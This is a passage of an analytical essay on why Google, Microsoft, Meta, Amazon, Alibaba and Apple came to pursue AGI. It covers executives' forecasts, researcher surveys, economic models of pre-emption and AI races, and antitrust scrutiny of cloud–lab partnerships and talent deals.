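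Within about a year, he went from expecting self-improvement in five to ten years to worrying about it now. His worry also suits his position, because Microsoft is selling a "humanist" superintelligence that stays under control, which is more attractive if other kinds are frightening. But saying he was "a little bit afraid" would have been enough for that sales pitch, and he also said that a capability his own industry is racing to build makes him very nervous. That could put customers off, so his worry is probably not only marketing.

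### Zuckerberg and Pichai

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg had no short definition of general intelligence. In July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He made his most testable prediction in April 2025, when he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI would write most of the code for Meta's Llama work within 12 to 18 months. This was bold at the time but looks reasonable now, since by early 2026 AI was writing about half of Google's code and Anthropic was claiming that AI wrote nearly all of its code. In July 2026, Zuckerberg admitted to his staff that he had been too optimistic about agents.

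Sundar Pichai talks about AGI less than his employees do. In June 2025 he guessed on a podcast that it would come slightly after 2030, but said the definition hardly mattered because progress by then would be so dramatic. That November he told the BBC that the AI boom had "elements of irrationality". He was about to approve a budget twice as large as the previous one, so he evidently still thought AI was worth the investment.

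### What is known about researchers

Interviewers often ask Hassabis and Nadella about AGI. Their employees' opinions are much harder to find out, and the best-known surveys were not designed to measure them.

The largest survey, from 2023, produced the median dates of 2047 and 2116. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or about 15%, replied. For the 2047 date, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because they chose people by their publications, the headline results combine answers from professors and employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta.

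The low response rate matters as well. Suppose half of those who replied thought that machines would reach that standard within 25 years. If none of the people who ignored the email agreed, the true share would be

0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%,

and if all of them agreed it would be 92.5%. The truth is surely much nearer the middle, but the survey itself can't show that.

A second survey, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, came out in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities. The large firms' own staff are probably more optimistic, because researchers who think that scaling is hopeless have a good reason not to work at a company that is betting on it. Neither survey measured this difference, and both predate the models of 2026.

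Open letters do identify signatories' employers. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. They included Hassabis, Suleyman and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, as well as Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Scott had been "highly skeptical" of an AGI breakthrough in January 2018. Signing required no sacrifice and the statement gave no date, but his signature suggests that he no longer thought of powerful AI as a distant fantasy.

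In June 2024, 13 people signed a letter asking AI companies to let employees warn the public about risks, including human extinction. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, and only two had worked at Google DeepMind. A month earlier, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, had signed an internal letter against military contracts. The number of signatures can't show which issue DeepMind's staff cared about more, because the organisers of the two letters approached different people in different ways. Nobody can estimate what share of staff agreed with either letter without knowing who saw it and declined to sign.

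Researchers' job changes also give some evidence of what they believe. David Luan said he was leaving Amazon because AGI was so close, and LeCun left Meta with a low opinion of the language models it was relying on. John Jumper's move to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer's to OpenAI in June 2026 are harder to interpret. People who had stopped believing in AGI would be unlikely to join either company, but the two men could have moved for better pay, more computing power or less bureaucracy. AI科技大本营 reported that Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% on the Monday after the news. Hassabis responded that Google had won its share of the talent market and still had the broadest research bench in the industry.

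Pay also makes it hard to tell what the people who join believe. A researcher who accepts $200 million from Meta may believe in superintelligence, but the offer would also persuade most people who don't. Those who turned Zuckerberg down are more informative. Some complained that his idea of superintelligence was vague, which suggests they took the subject seriously enough to want a plan.

### The rest of the workforce

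All of this concerns a small minority of employees. After the job cuts of October 2025, Meta Superintelligence Labs had just under 3,000 people in a company of about 78,000, or less than 4%. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, most of whom work in warehouses and delivery. A survey of people who publish at machine-learning conferences leaves out nearly everyone who sells advertisements, runs data centres or maintains office software.

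Working on AI also does not show that someone believes in AGI. The employees Meta moved into AI teams during its May 2026 layoffs had strong reasons to accept the move and sound enthusiastic about it. Google's ranking of teams by their use of its coding agent does not show belief either, because an employee who thinks the agents are overrated will still use them if a manager is tracking usage.

An internal poll would be informative only if staff trusted that it was anonymous and if researchers and salespeople understood its definition of AGI the same way. The company would also have little to gain from publishing the results. If most staff were sceptical, investors would ask why the company was spending so much, and if most employees expected AGI within three years, those employees would probably be worried about their jobs.

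### Talk of AGI as hype

Some scholars think it is more useful to study the effects of what leaders say about AGI than to ask what they privately believe. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype, which has to pay off soon or disappoint, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at an undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such a promise now, so it can keep attracting money and attention for a very long time.

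Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty helps the people promising AGI. The uncertainties concern AGI itself (what it is, what it's for, when it will come and what it will be worth) and its consequences for government, the economy, geopolitics, ethics and human survival. In this account, technologists respond with "sociotechnical fictions", which are scenarios and metaphors that people treat almost as facts because they come from scientists and engineers. Venture capitalists then fund the most exciting fictions, and the funding makes them look more credible.

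A vaguely defined technology can also survive a disappointment that would end a precisely defined one. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts AGI with insulin, which has one purpose. If a new insulin doesn't control blood sugar, its makers can't claim they were pursuing something else. AGI's promoters have more room to redefine their goal. Meta, for example, stretches the term "personal superintelligence" to cover an agent that buys tea.

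This theoretical paper interprets statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters. It can show that they fit the pattern, but it has no comparison group. Early promoters of the internet also made sweeping promises without dates, so an analyst in 1995 could have found plenty of deep hype about a technology that did change the world. The paper's emphasis on venture capital also fits OpenAI better than Google or Microsoft, which for years funded their AI from profits.

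The leaders' latest forecasts don't fit the definition very well either, because they have deadlines. Hassabis's window closes in late 2029 and Suleyman's in 2028. The forecasts may still be ordinary hype. The leaders could avoid being proved wrong by redefining AGI, a term whose meaning has changed before, but Hassabis will find that harder than most because he has described a test for it.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, used a more systematic method on 14 texts that leading AI executives had published between 2017 and 2025. He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best solution to social problems. He labelled individual sentences with codes. "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", for instance, counts both as a claim that technology drives progress and as a vision of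 utopia. He then gave each text two scores:

adherence = pro-doctrine score − anti-doctrine score

balance = smaller score ÷ larger score

A text with a hypothetical 40 points for the doctrine and 4 against would score 36 on adherence and 10% on balance, which would make it clear advocacy. A text with 40 points for and 36 against would score 4 and 90%, which suggests a writer arguing both sides. The balance score is useful because a low adherence score could come from either a text that argues hard on both sides or one that barely mentions the subject.

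Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of positions in Silicon Valley. After ChatGPT came out, the texts he studied became more polarised and, on the whole, more favourable to the doctrine. He also noticed that executives often admit a risk mainly to introduce more technology as the answer. Zuckerberg's second letter, which came out too late for the study, fits this pattern when it proposes faster cures as a defence against engineered diseases. But an executive who sincerely thought better medicine was the best defence would write the same thing.

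Fourteen texts is a small sample, particularly when he divides it into those from before and after ChatGPT, and a different reader might code some sentences differently. He calls the scores heuristics and writes that they are not objective measures of anyone's beliefs.

Olson's complaint is more practical. In her column, she says she would like companies to replace AGI with measurable goals, such as cutting diagnostic errors by 30%. She cites a group of researchers, including Google's former AI ethics lead Margaret Mitchell, who asked the industry in early 2025 to stop treating AGI as its overriding aim. They thought the term was too vague for good science. One scientist described AGI to Olson as "the rapture for nerds". Even if these criticisms are right, the leaders may well believe what they say about AGI.

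### Whether private words match

Many of the leaders said the same things in private, or when doing so put them at a disadvantage, which counts against the cynical version of these criticisms. The investors who heard Hassabis's plan to "solve intelligence" in 2010 were confused, "but we really meant it", he recalled at Stanford in 2026, according to McDowell (2026). Founders tend to remember their early convictions generously, but other evidence supports him. Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) notes that machines couldn't reliably tell a cat from a dog at the time. Hassabis told his Cannes audience that working on neural networks was then close to career suicide, even in universities. He and his co-founders also gave up some bargaining power by demanding an ethics board from Google.

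Legg's record is even harder to explain as salesmanship. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He had been publishing roughly that forecast for more than ten years, starting when it was more likely to embarrass him than to raise money. Brin, too, wrote of a "final race to A.G.I." in a memo to his own staff, then directed scarce computing power towards AI self-improvement.

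Microsoft's documents show that the senior technologists who discussed AGI before its 2019 investment in OpenAI privately doubted that it was near. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has put "AGI" in quotation marks, which suggests similar skepticism there.

The private record therefore supports the sincerity of people who came to AGI before it was profitable, such as Hassabis, Legg and probably Suleyman, much better than that of the executives who hired or funded them. It can't show whether any of them are right about the dates. Kanchwala notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar prediction in January 2025, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years, and that agreement on a number doesn't make it correct. These people read one another's forecasts, and several of them used to work together.

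## Did competition from AI labs cause the change?

Most of the executives who hired or funded the early believers in AGI did not share their conviction, so something else must have persuaded the large firms to adopt AGI as a goal. The usual explanation is competition from frontier labs, and from ChatGPT in particular, but it fits some firms well and others badly.

| Firm | Date of commitment | Trigger in internal documents | Rival feared | Before any lab threatened it |
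|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January 2014 (bought DeepMind); April 2023 (merged its labs) | None public for 2014; a reported "code red" in December 2022; Brin's memos of 2025 and 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Ran Google Brain, published the transformer, held back LaMDA |
| Microsoft | July 2019 (funded OpenAI); November 2025 (own superintelligence team) | Scott's 2019 email on Google's lead | Amazon, then Google | Sold OpenAI discounted computing |
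| Meta | January 2024 (general intelligence); June 2025 (superintelligence) | None public; Bosworth points to Llama 4's poor reception | OpenAI | Tried to get DeepMind, ran FAIR |
| Amazon | 2023 (AGI organisation; later largely dropped the name) | None public | Unclear; it wanted a better Alexa | Supplied OpenAI's computing |
| Alibaba | February 2025 | None public | DeepSeek | Ran China's largest cloud business |
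| Apple | None | None public | Makers of new AI devices | Built Siri |

The evidence about what triggered the change is very uneven. Microsoft's emails show executives arguing about a decision before they made it, while Brin wrote his memos years after Google had committed itself. What outsiders know about Meta, Amazon and Alibaba comes mostly from interviews, speeches and news reports, in which people explain past decisions and tend to make them look sensible.

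### Fear of the labs

If fear of the labs caused the change, a firm would have done little about AGI until a lab threatened its business, and then moved fast. Meta fits this pattern fairly well. In June 2023 its priorities were the metaverse and AI products, and seven months later its long-term goal was general intelligence. Google merged its two labs within five months of ChatGPT's release. Alibaba announced its AGI goal a month after DeepSeek released R1.

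The two earliest commitments came too soon for competition from AI labs to have caused them. Google bought DeepMind almost two years before OpenAI existed. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it had already supplied the company with computing, and the competitor it worried about was Google.

Google's behaviour between those dates is also puzzling, because it had a good chatbot before OpenAI did but didn't release it. The Conversation argues that firms are more often disrupted because they lack imagination, or fear that a new business will damage the old one, than because they lack technology or resources.

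Economists have a more exact version of that fear. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, traces it to Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that a monopolist shielded from competition has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer has. Suppose a new technology would earn its owner 100. A firm already earning 80 from the old technology would lose that income if it switched, so the gains are

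established firm: 100 − 80 = 20

newcomer: 100 − 0 = 100.

A new technology that would replace an established firm's existing profits is worth less to that firm than to a newcomer, so the newcomer may develop it when the established firm wouldn't. Economists call this the replacement effect. It describes Google in 2022 quite well, because Google had search advertising income to lose and OpenAI didn't. Search advertising still brought in 56% of Google's revenue in early 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Beyond Search*, and Fortune wrote that chatbots threatened to "cannibalize" that business.

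Arrow's monopolist can safely do nothing, because nobody else can enter its market. Suppose instead that a lab is about to launch the new technology, and that this will cut the established firm's profit from 80 to 30. If the firm can still win the new market for itself, its gain from the technology is now 100 − 30 = 70, which is more than the cost of 50. The gain is larger than before only because the firm would now earn less by doing nothing. This is probably the best economic explanation of why Google hurried to release products it had been holding back.

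In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery took the argument further. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but would earn only 40 if a competitor entered. The entrant would also earn 40, so their combined profit would be 80, less than the monopolist's 100 because competition lowers prices. The monopolist will pay up to 60 to keep the entrant out, while the entrant will pay at most 40 to get in. The monopolist should therefore outbid the entrant and keep its monopoly, a strategy called pre-emption.

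Google's purchase of DeepMind looks a little like pre-emption, but frontier AI meets few of the conditions Gilbert lists for it: the highest spender must be almost certain to win, the winner must be perfectly protected from imitators, there must be no other way into the market, and the entrant must be unable to bargain with the monopolist.

Google could buy DeepMind, but it couldn't stop Altman and Musk from founding OpenAI the following year. In the example, outbidding one lab costs a little over 40 and saves 60, but outbidding two costs over 80, which is more than the 60 saved. The labs were also very willing to bargain. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could buy shares in them, which costs less than keeping them out and pays off if they succeed.

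Uncertainty also weakens the case for pre-emption. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that if research spending raises the odds of an invention but doesn't guarantee it, the established firm can invest less than its challenger. Gilbert adds that this result holds most clearly when the invention is big enough to make the old technology irrelevant. The result fits Google's reluctance to release a chatbot better than its research budget, since the company was paying for two large labs throughout.

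Neither of Google's fears has come true so far. Its search revenue rose 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*. In a survey that February, 71% of consumers had used Google in the past month to search for products to buy, and 26% had used ChatGPT. Gilbert explains that a company selling both the old product and the new one can sometimes earn more from the pair than a newcomer can from the new one alone. Google's managers couldn't have known in December 2022 how its search business would fare, so their alarm may well have been sincere but mistaken.

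### Rivalry among the large firms

The large firms may have been reacting mainly to one another. If so, we would expect them to have acted when another large firm gained ground, whether or not a lab threatened them. Microsoft is by far the best example. It courted OpenAI in 2016 because of Amazon and invested in it in 2019 because of Google.

Scott's 2019 email also shows how a firm could copy an AGI project without believing in AGI, because pursuing such an ambitious goal would force it to improve its engineering. OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain interested Scott because of "the scale of their ambition". He and Nadella discussed how this ambition was leading the labs to design better data centres, chips and software. He thought the ambitions of Microsoft's own teams had been too limited.

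Competition from AI labs doesn't easily explain Amazon's behaviour. Amazon was OpenAI's first big cloud supplier and lost the business to Microsoft in 2016. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the contract, "especially on marketing commits", according to emails reviewed by GeekWire. This is only Altman's account, but a company that feared falling behind in AI would probably have given way on marketing. Amazon didn't set up an AGI organisation until about four years after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

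Rivalry among the large firms is hard to separate from competition with the labs, because they were funding the labs. When ChatGPT alarmed Google, Microsoft was already OpenAI's main backer.

Large technology firms also influenced the AI labs. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as an answer to Google, partly because Google had bought DeepMind. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, as a non-profit, raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion Musk had wanted to announce. It needed a rich partner, and Microsoft agreed to be one because it was afraid of Google. OpenAI then released the chatbot that frightened Google and forced it to change, eight years after the DeepMind purchase.

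### Founders' conviction

If founders' beliefs caused the change, firms whose founders still had power should have invested early and kept investing even without a profit. Google, then run by its co-founder Larry Page, did this with DeepMind. Microsoft, by contrast, invested in OpenAI even though its founder Bill Gates opposed the investment.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, but until recently he was using that control to build the metaverse. His control therefore helps explain how fast and how far Meta turned towards superintelligence, but not why it chose that direction.

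People who were convinced early about AGI mostly started labs. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) notes that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build AGI, while Meta and Microsoft took a similar path later.

Conviction also does not explain when companies began spending heavily. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, noted that Amazon, Alphabet, Intel, Microsoft and Apple each had a research budget above $10 billion a year, yet no AI lab had secured even a few billion a year. They took this as a sign that nobody had made a convincing case that AGI was within reach. They estimated that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was more than private companies could effectively afford. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon now each spend more than that on capital projects, though only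 part of it goes to frontier research. Page, Brin and Hassabis had already held their views for many years by 2020, so something else must have changed.

The companies may have changed strategy because the evidence changed. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts made with several methods have moved earlier over the past five years. Some forecasts tied to specific abilities went from 50 years away to five. If leaders at different companies were watching the same models improve, they could have changed their minds at about the same time without reacting to competitors.

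### Customers and the wage bill

The simplest explanation is that people wanted AI and the firms set out to sell it to them. If so, spending should track customer orders, and companies with cloud businesses should spend the most. There was certainly demand. Altman told Nadella in a text message quoted by GeekWire that by late January 2023 ChatGPT had reached its capacity of 6 million users a day and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Google's cloud business fit this explanation well.

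Customer demand can't explain why Google bought DeepMind in 2014, when the lab had no product. It only weakly explains Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was an expensive customer with very little revenue. It also fits Meta poorly, because Meta has few outside customers for its computing. A cloud company that builds data centres for OpenAI is responding to both a customer and a competitor.

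Ordinary software sales may also be too small to justify what the firms are spending. Aguirre, who campaigns against building AGI, argues that large technology companies mainly want AI that replaces workers, because it would let them capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion of annual output. Alibaba's Eddie Wu made a similar calculation when he told investors that wages account for about half of world GDP.

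A rough example shows why this would interest a chief executive. Half of $100 trillion is $50 trillion. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of that work, and its sellers charge a fifth of the wages it replaces. They would earn

$50 trillion × 0.1 × 0.2 = $1 trillion a year,

which is more than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. The weak point is the fifth. If six companies sell equally good AI workers, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running them, and employers will keep most of the savings.

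The labour explanation fits the rush to build coding agents, because programmers are expensive and software is easy to test. It explains the timing less well. The world's wage bill was already enormous in 2014, but most of the firms only pursued it in 2023 or later, once success seemed more likely.

There is also little direct evidence that the prospect of replacing human workers motivated the American firms. Wu publicly gave it as a reason, but the reasons in the released Microsoft emails and Brin's memos are different. Zuckerberg has publicly rejected it as Meta's aim, although an agent that manages people's finances would presumably replace some accountants.

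### Apple, and too few cases

Apple saw the same chatbot as other large technology firms and had the cash to respond, but it did not start an AGI programme. Competition from AI labs was therefore not enough by itself to make a firm pursue AGI.

The pre-emption example suggests why. Suppose Apple makes a profit of 100 from its phones, and still makes 100 after a lab launches a chatbot, because people use the chatbot on their phones. Keeping the lab out is then worth nothing to Apple, and it can rent a model from Google. If personal agents later made the phone less important and cut Apple's profit to 60, having its own model could be worth up to 40. If this explanation is right, Apple should become much more ambitious about AI once agents start to hurt iPhone sales. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong.

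Apple differs from the other firms in more than one way. It has no cloud business that could serve AI customers and no founder in charge. Meta has no large cloud business either, but Zuckerberg controls it. Amazon and Microsoft are run by hired chief executives but have very large cloud businesses. This pattern suggests that a firm needed either a cloud business or a determined founder before it would spend heavily on frontier AI.

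With only six firms, such a pattern could easily be a coincidence. If each of the four explanations can be present or absent at a firm, there are 16 possible combinations, and six firms can cover at most six of them. The firms also aren't independent cases, because they watched one another, hired one another's staff and invested in the same labs.

The release of ChatGPT makes the effect of competition even harder to isolate. Within a few weeks, Google and Meta learned that they had a dangerous new competitor, that large language models worked better than many people had thought, and that the public badly wanted chatbots. Even complete access to the firms' emails might not show which discovery mattered most, since an executive could have been responding to all three.

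Competition from the labs probably explains most of the urgency at Google and Meta after 2022. It doesn't explain why Google bought DeepMind, and it explains Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI only if Google's own researchers count as a lab. Demand explains the later growth in spending better than it explains the stated goal of AGI. That goal seems to have come from people such as Hassabis, and the large firms acquired it by buying or funding their companies, or by trying to hire them.

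### What a model of the race adds

Once several companies are trying to build the same technology, competition can also affect how carefully they do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

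A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a competitor does, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

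*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If the five teams' enmity falls by half, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. More information can make things worse. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a close competitor gives the leader a reason to take risks.

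The model assumes that firms are already racing, so it can't explain why a firm joined. The large firms do seem to fit its assumption that a team can move faster by being less cautious. After ChatGPT came out, Google planned to shorten its ethics reviews and accept more risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour in a simplified race game, where players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though they had much less to lose than Google does.

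The firms fit the model's other assumptions less well. The model has one winner, but a leading AI system often stays ahead for only weeks, and Nadella and Jassy both expect several to coexist. The model also treats teams' capabilities as independent, but Microsoft has had access to OpenAI's research methods. Teams in the model know either everything or nothing about their competitors' capabilities, whereas real firms see one another's released systems and have to guess about the rest.

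Enmity also varies widely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, defines enmity as how bad a firm considers another firm's victory compared with a disaster. Amazon would surely mind a victory by Anthropic or OpenAI less than one by Google, because it owns shares in both labs. If the model is right about enmity, those investments make the race a little safer.

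It isn't clear that the firms are racing in the strict sense. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says an actor races if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Such an actor should also try to slow its competitors down. Google doesn't meet that standard, because it rents Anthropic the chips it needs.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Even without a prize for winning, each lab has reasons to hurry, because it values earlier success and bears only part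 of the danger it creates. Gan calculates that these reasons are far too weak to explain the 18-month pace, and attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership.

That result depends heavily on how Gan set up the model. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that pace. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever the other causes can't explain. The labs in the model also gain nothing from serving customers, which is one of the main reasons Amazon and Microsoft buy chips.

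## Effects on competition among AI developers

The large firms compete with labs that they partly own and supply with computing power. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Competition authorities have spent several years examining whether these arrangements help new developers or keep them dependent on the large firms.

### Money and chips in exchange for models

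In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of America's two antitrust agencies, ordered the five companies to hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The table gives the public figures the staff collected.

| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | What the lab agreed to spend on its partner's cloud |
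|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had therefore promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. The FTC's staff call this circular spending, and it gives a cloud company an advantage over other investors. Suppose the company buys $4 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends all of it on the company's cloud. If computing that sells for $1 costs 60 cents to supply, the company's net cost is

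$4 billion − $4 billion + 0.6 × $4 billion = $2.4 billion

for shares that would cost a pension fund $4 billion. The advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because the company could have sold the same computing to someone else at full price.

The cloud companies also got information. At least one could see its partner lab's weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on the lab's outputs. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one contract effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. In return, the labs got chips, often at a large discount. One of the five companies believed that only a few developers would be able to go beyond the best models of the time, and that having a cloud partner was important for staying among them.

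The staff worried that such deals could leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it hard for labs to switch cloud providers, and give cloud companies secrets they could use to compete with their own partners. They presented these as possibilities to watch and had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the report only in part and stressed what AI could do for innovation and growth.

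Britain's CMA examined the same partnerships under merger law and did not pursue any of them further. In autumn 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's investment fell outside its powers. It ended its Microsoft–OpenAI inquiry the following March. The European Commission had already concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. But merger law covers control and influence, and a lab can be free of both and still need its shareholder's chips to operate.

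Regulators and courts have found more problems in cloud computing and distribution. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure, and that competition was not working well. In September a US judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app. In December the European Commission began investigating a Meta policy that kept other companies' AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

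The labs have become less dependent on any single partner since the FTC's study. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, and Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That is more than three times what the three cloud companies had invested in the two labs combined by January 2025. Anthropic now depends less on these companies for investment but still needs their chips.

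### Hiring a company without buying it

Under American law, a company that plans to buy another company or its assets must notify the government if the deal is large enough (more than $119.5 million in 2024), and then usually wait 30 days. A licence-and-hire deal may not require notification, because employees aren't assets that can be bought and a start-up that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology. The government can challenge the deal later, but the staff will already have moved.

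Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas helped build Google's early chatbots but left in 2021, frustrated that the company would not release them to the public. Their start-up, Character.AI, let people talk to invented characters, and investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid $2.7 billion. Character.AI used much of the money to buy out its investors at about two and a half times the 2023 valuation.

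Everyone with bargaining power therefore got roughly what a sale would have given them. If Google mainly wanted the people, it paid about $90 million for each of them, although the price also covered the licence. Character.AI kept its app but largely gave up building its own large models. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a merger review. Shazeer, the most valuable part of the deal for Google, became one of Gemini's technical leaders but left for OpenAI in June 2026, after less than two years.

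European authorities have been more willing to treat such a deal as a merger. The CMA, the European Commission and Germany's cartel office all took that view of Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024. Only the CMA went on to review the deal, which it cleared. The Commission dropped the case after the EU's highest court limited its power to take cases that national authorities could not review themselves, and the German office found that Inflection had too little business in Germany for a review.

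Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were all training their own large models at the start of 2024, and all three had stopped or cut back by the end of the year. Investors might argue that none of the three was likely to catch OpenAI, and that they would fund fewer start-ups if large firms could not rescue the ones that failed. This argument is fair for Inflection and Adept but less convincing for Character.AI, which had millions of users.

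### What a researcher is worth

OpenAI paid its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing. In 2025 Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package reportedly worth more than $200 million. Spread over five years, that is about 20 times Sutskever's 2016 pay each year.

Part of the reason is the size of the computing budgets. If a researcher finds a way to make training and running models 2% more efficient, a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing for them saves

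0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million a year.

An idea that cuts computing costs by 2 percent saves $1 million for a start-up that spends $50 million, and proportionally more for a larger company. The company with the most chips can therefore afford to pay the most for staff, and a small developer will struggle to match its offers even if it would make better use of the people it wants to hire.

Yet the large firms have lost many of the people they could afford to keep. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way, though some of that imbalance must come from Anthropic's rapid growth. In the summer of 2026, Google lost John Jumper to Anthropic, Shazeer to OpenAI and Jeff Dean to a start-up of his own.

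The movement of researchers between developers makes it hard for any company to keep a lead. California, where most of the developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher can't legally take code to the next job but will remember which experiments failed, and that can save a new employer months of work. DeepMind has reportedly made some staff in Britain wait up to a year before joining a rival, a long time in a field where models are overtaken within weeks.

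### The best models stay closed

A small developer that can download a model's weights starts with the most expensive part of the work already done. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, and released the weights for free. A developer that has to rent a model pays the model's owner for every use, and the owner may also sell a competing product.

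Meta and Alibaba now withhold the weights of their most capable models, the ones that could compete commercially with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best. The main exceptions, such as Amazon and Moonshot, are companies that earn their money elsewhere or are still trying to win customers.

How much the retreat harms a small developer depends on its product. Unilever's trade-claims system ran well on tuned open-weight models. Open-weight models are less suited to agents that have to work unsupervised for many hours, since Amazon's open-weight Ergo did far worse than Claude Fable 5.2 on very long tasks. Most start-ups cannot afford to train a competitive model from scratch. In an April 2024 interview that the FTC report cites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

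### More leaders, few suppliers

Since 2023 more companies have reached the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023. In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were within five points of one another on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google rejoined the leaders in November.

Sales are harder to interpret. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, a large shareholder in Anthropic, estimates how companies divide their spending on access to language models.

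| Share of business spending | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| Everyone else | 31% | 12% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. For the three named companies this gives

2023: 50² + 12² + 7² = 2,693

2025: 27² + 40² + 21² = 2,770.

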